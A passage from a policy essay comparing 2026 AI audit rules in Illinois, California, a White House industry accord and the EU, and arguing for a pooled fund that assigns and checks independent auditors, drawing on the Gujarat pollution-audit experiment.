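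In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. All of these leave the choice of auditor to the developer.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Large developers, every year | No, SB 813 is a voluntary framework | They promised one, but no law requires it |
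| Access | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No developer has to admit an auditor | Not specified in published accounts |
| Conflict rules | No financial interest beyond the fee, which can't depend on the result | Registered auditors must meet standards for independence | The auditor must be "independent" |
| Status in October 2026 | Enacted, with audits starting in 2028 | Signed on 9 September | Signed on 29 September |

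### Illinois

The Illinois law is the strictest of the three. It requires large developers to be audited, which the earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must assess whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later.

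Auditors in Illinois will be legally entitled to evidence that outside reviewers have so far seen only with a company's permission. This includes unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law does not seem to guarantee any particular kind of model access or usage data. Auditors and developers will probably disagree about what is "reasonably necessary".

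Under the Illinois law, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's results, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, describes the audit fee as the only financial tie allowed. On a strict reading, SecureBio could not audit a company that licenses its biology tests. Anthropic's own conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers leave open whether such an arrangement would be allowed.

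But the developer still hires the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. In this respect the law resembles Gujarat's original system, which also had competence requirements and penalties on paper. An auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient even if every fee is fixed in advance.

AI auditors may care more about their reputations than the pollution auditors did, because there will be few of them and part of their work will be public. Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with few auditors can give them better incentives, but they think recent American history shows that these incentives are not enough to keep reports reliable without a regulator's oversight.

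The scope of the audit may be a bigger limitation. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill that the legislature passed, developers must have a framework covering their assessment of catastrophic risk, their safeguards and their security. If a framework promises biological classifiers on every route to the model, an auditor might well find a route without them. But a company can pass the audit by following a framework that assumes the wrong kind of attacker.

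Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. Law firms differ on what the state receives. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the emergency management agency and the attorney general get a redacted copy, while Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) mentions only "the audit report". If Latham & Watkins are right, only the developer would receive the full text, and the state might never see the most sensitive criticism of a threat model. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so investigators could perhaps obtain it later.

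The law also gives employees an anonymous way to report problems inside the company. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the company must update the employee every month and send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California bills on the same day. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January and sets up "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI systems. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, says these organisations must have appropriate expertise. Under an earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, they could check whether a model complied with state law or assess it against an "advanced safety standard". Such a standard could cover whether a developer's threat model considers the right attackers, which a compliance audit might not.

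A company unsure of its safeguards can decline to take part in a voluntary system. Such a system may still be useful if customers or insurers start to expect an assessment, but the first companies to volunteer will probably be those that expect to do well.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A March 2026 draft prohibited conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, according to AGORA's summary, *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. CalMatters reports that registered auditors may not retaliate against staff who report wrongdoing, and that the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry.

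The threat of removal is useful only if someone finds out that an audit was wrong. Gujarat could also revoke an auditor's certification, but before the experiment its regulator reviewed most audits only as a formality. California would have more reason to remove careless auditors if it repeated some of their tests. The bill creates a fund to run the registry, but companies would still pay their auditors.

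### The White House accord and Europe

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. They agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the controls are meant to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

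The board committee is an improvement over sending criticism only to the executives who want to release a model. But the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies will meet to set the standards themselves. President Trump said AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026) described the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

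The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), outside auditors will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". That could expose a classifier that someone has switched off, but it could miss one that works as intended and protects against the wrong threat. The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

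The European Union's code of practice asks companies that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, except in some cases, such as when a company searches early and finds nobody suitable. The company chooses the evaluators here too, although the European Commission can separately appoint its own experts to test a model already on the market.

### Pooled money and assigned auditors

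The common fund proposed in Tech Policy Press would go further than any of these rules. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the fund should also choose the auditor and pay someone else to repeat part of the audit. If developers could still pick their own auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if the fund paid them.

Who runs the fund also matters. The nuclear industry's choice of Wackenhut shows the risk of letting a lobby group run it. A public body would have less reason to protect developers, but it would be open to political pressure, as the British and American testing institutes are.

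One objection is cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that their reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from reduced pollution. Nobody can make a similar calculation with much confidence for audits meant to prevent rare attacks. Fees are unlikely to trouble the largest AI companies, but the audits would also take time from the engineers who maintain the safeguards. Both the fees and the lost time would burden a smaller developer more, so contributions to the fund would probably have to depend on a company's size.

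Secrecy is a more serious problem. A developer could reasonably refuse to show its biological weapons threat model to an assigned reviewer who has weak computer security or also advises a competitor. But if it could reject reviewers without giving a reason, it could keep rejecting them until it got a lenient one. One solution would be to let the developer object in writing on grounds of security or conflict of interest, and have the fund decide. The fund could publish how many objections each developer makes without revealing anything sensitive.

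The shortage of qualified people is the hardest objection to answer. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association argues that the audits Illinois requires have no standard method and no recognised class of auditors yet. The association is a trade group with an interest in delaying the law, but the problem is real. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted assigned plants than the researchers could accommodate. But if only three groups could review a biological threat model, and two of them had sold tests to the developer, a random draw could only select the third.

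A guaranteed source of work would encourage more people to become AI auditors, and the 2028 start date in Illinois gives them some time. A fund could also assign an auditor to the same company for several years, which Duflo and colleagues suggest when learning about a client takes a lot of effort. Long assignments risk capture, as with a standing red team. Repeating a sample of the auditor's tests each year could reveal careless or dishonest measurements, but the fund would need a new reviewer to question the auditor's judgement about who might attack.
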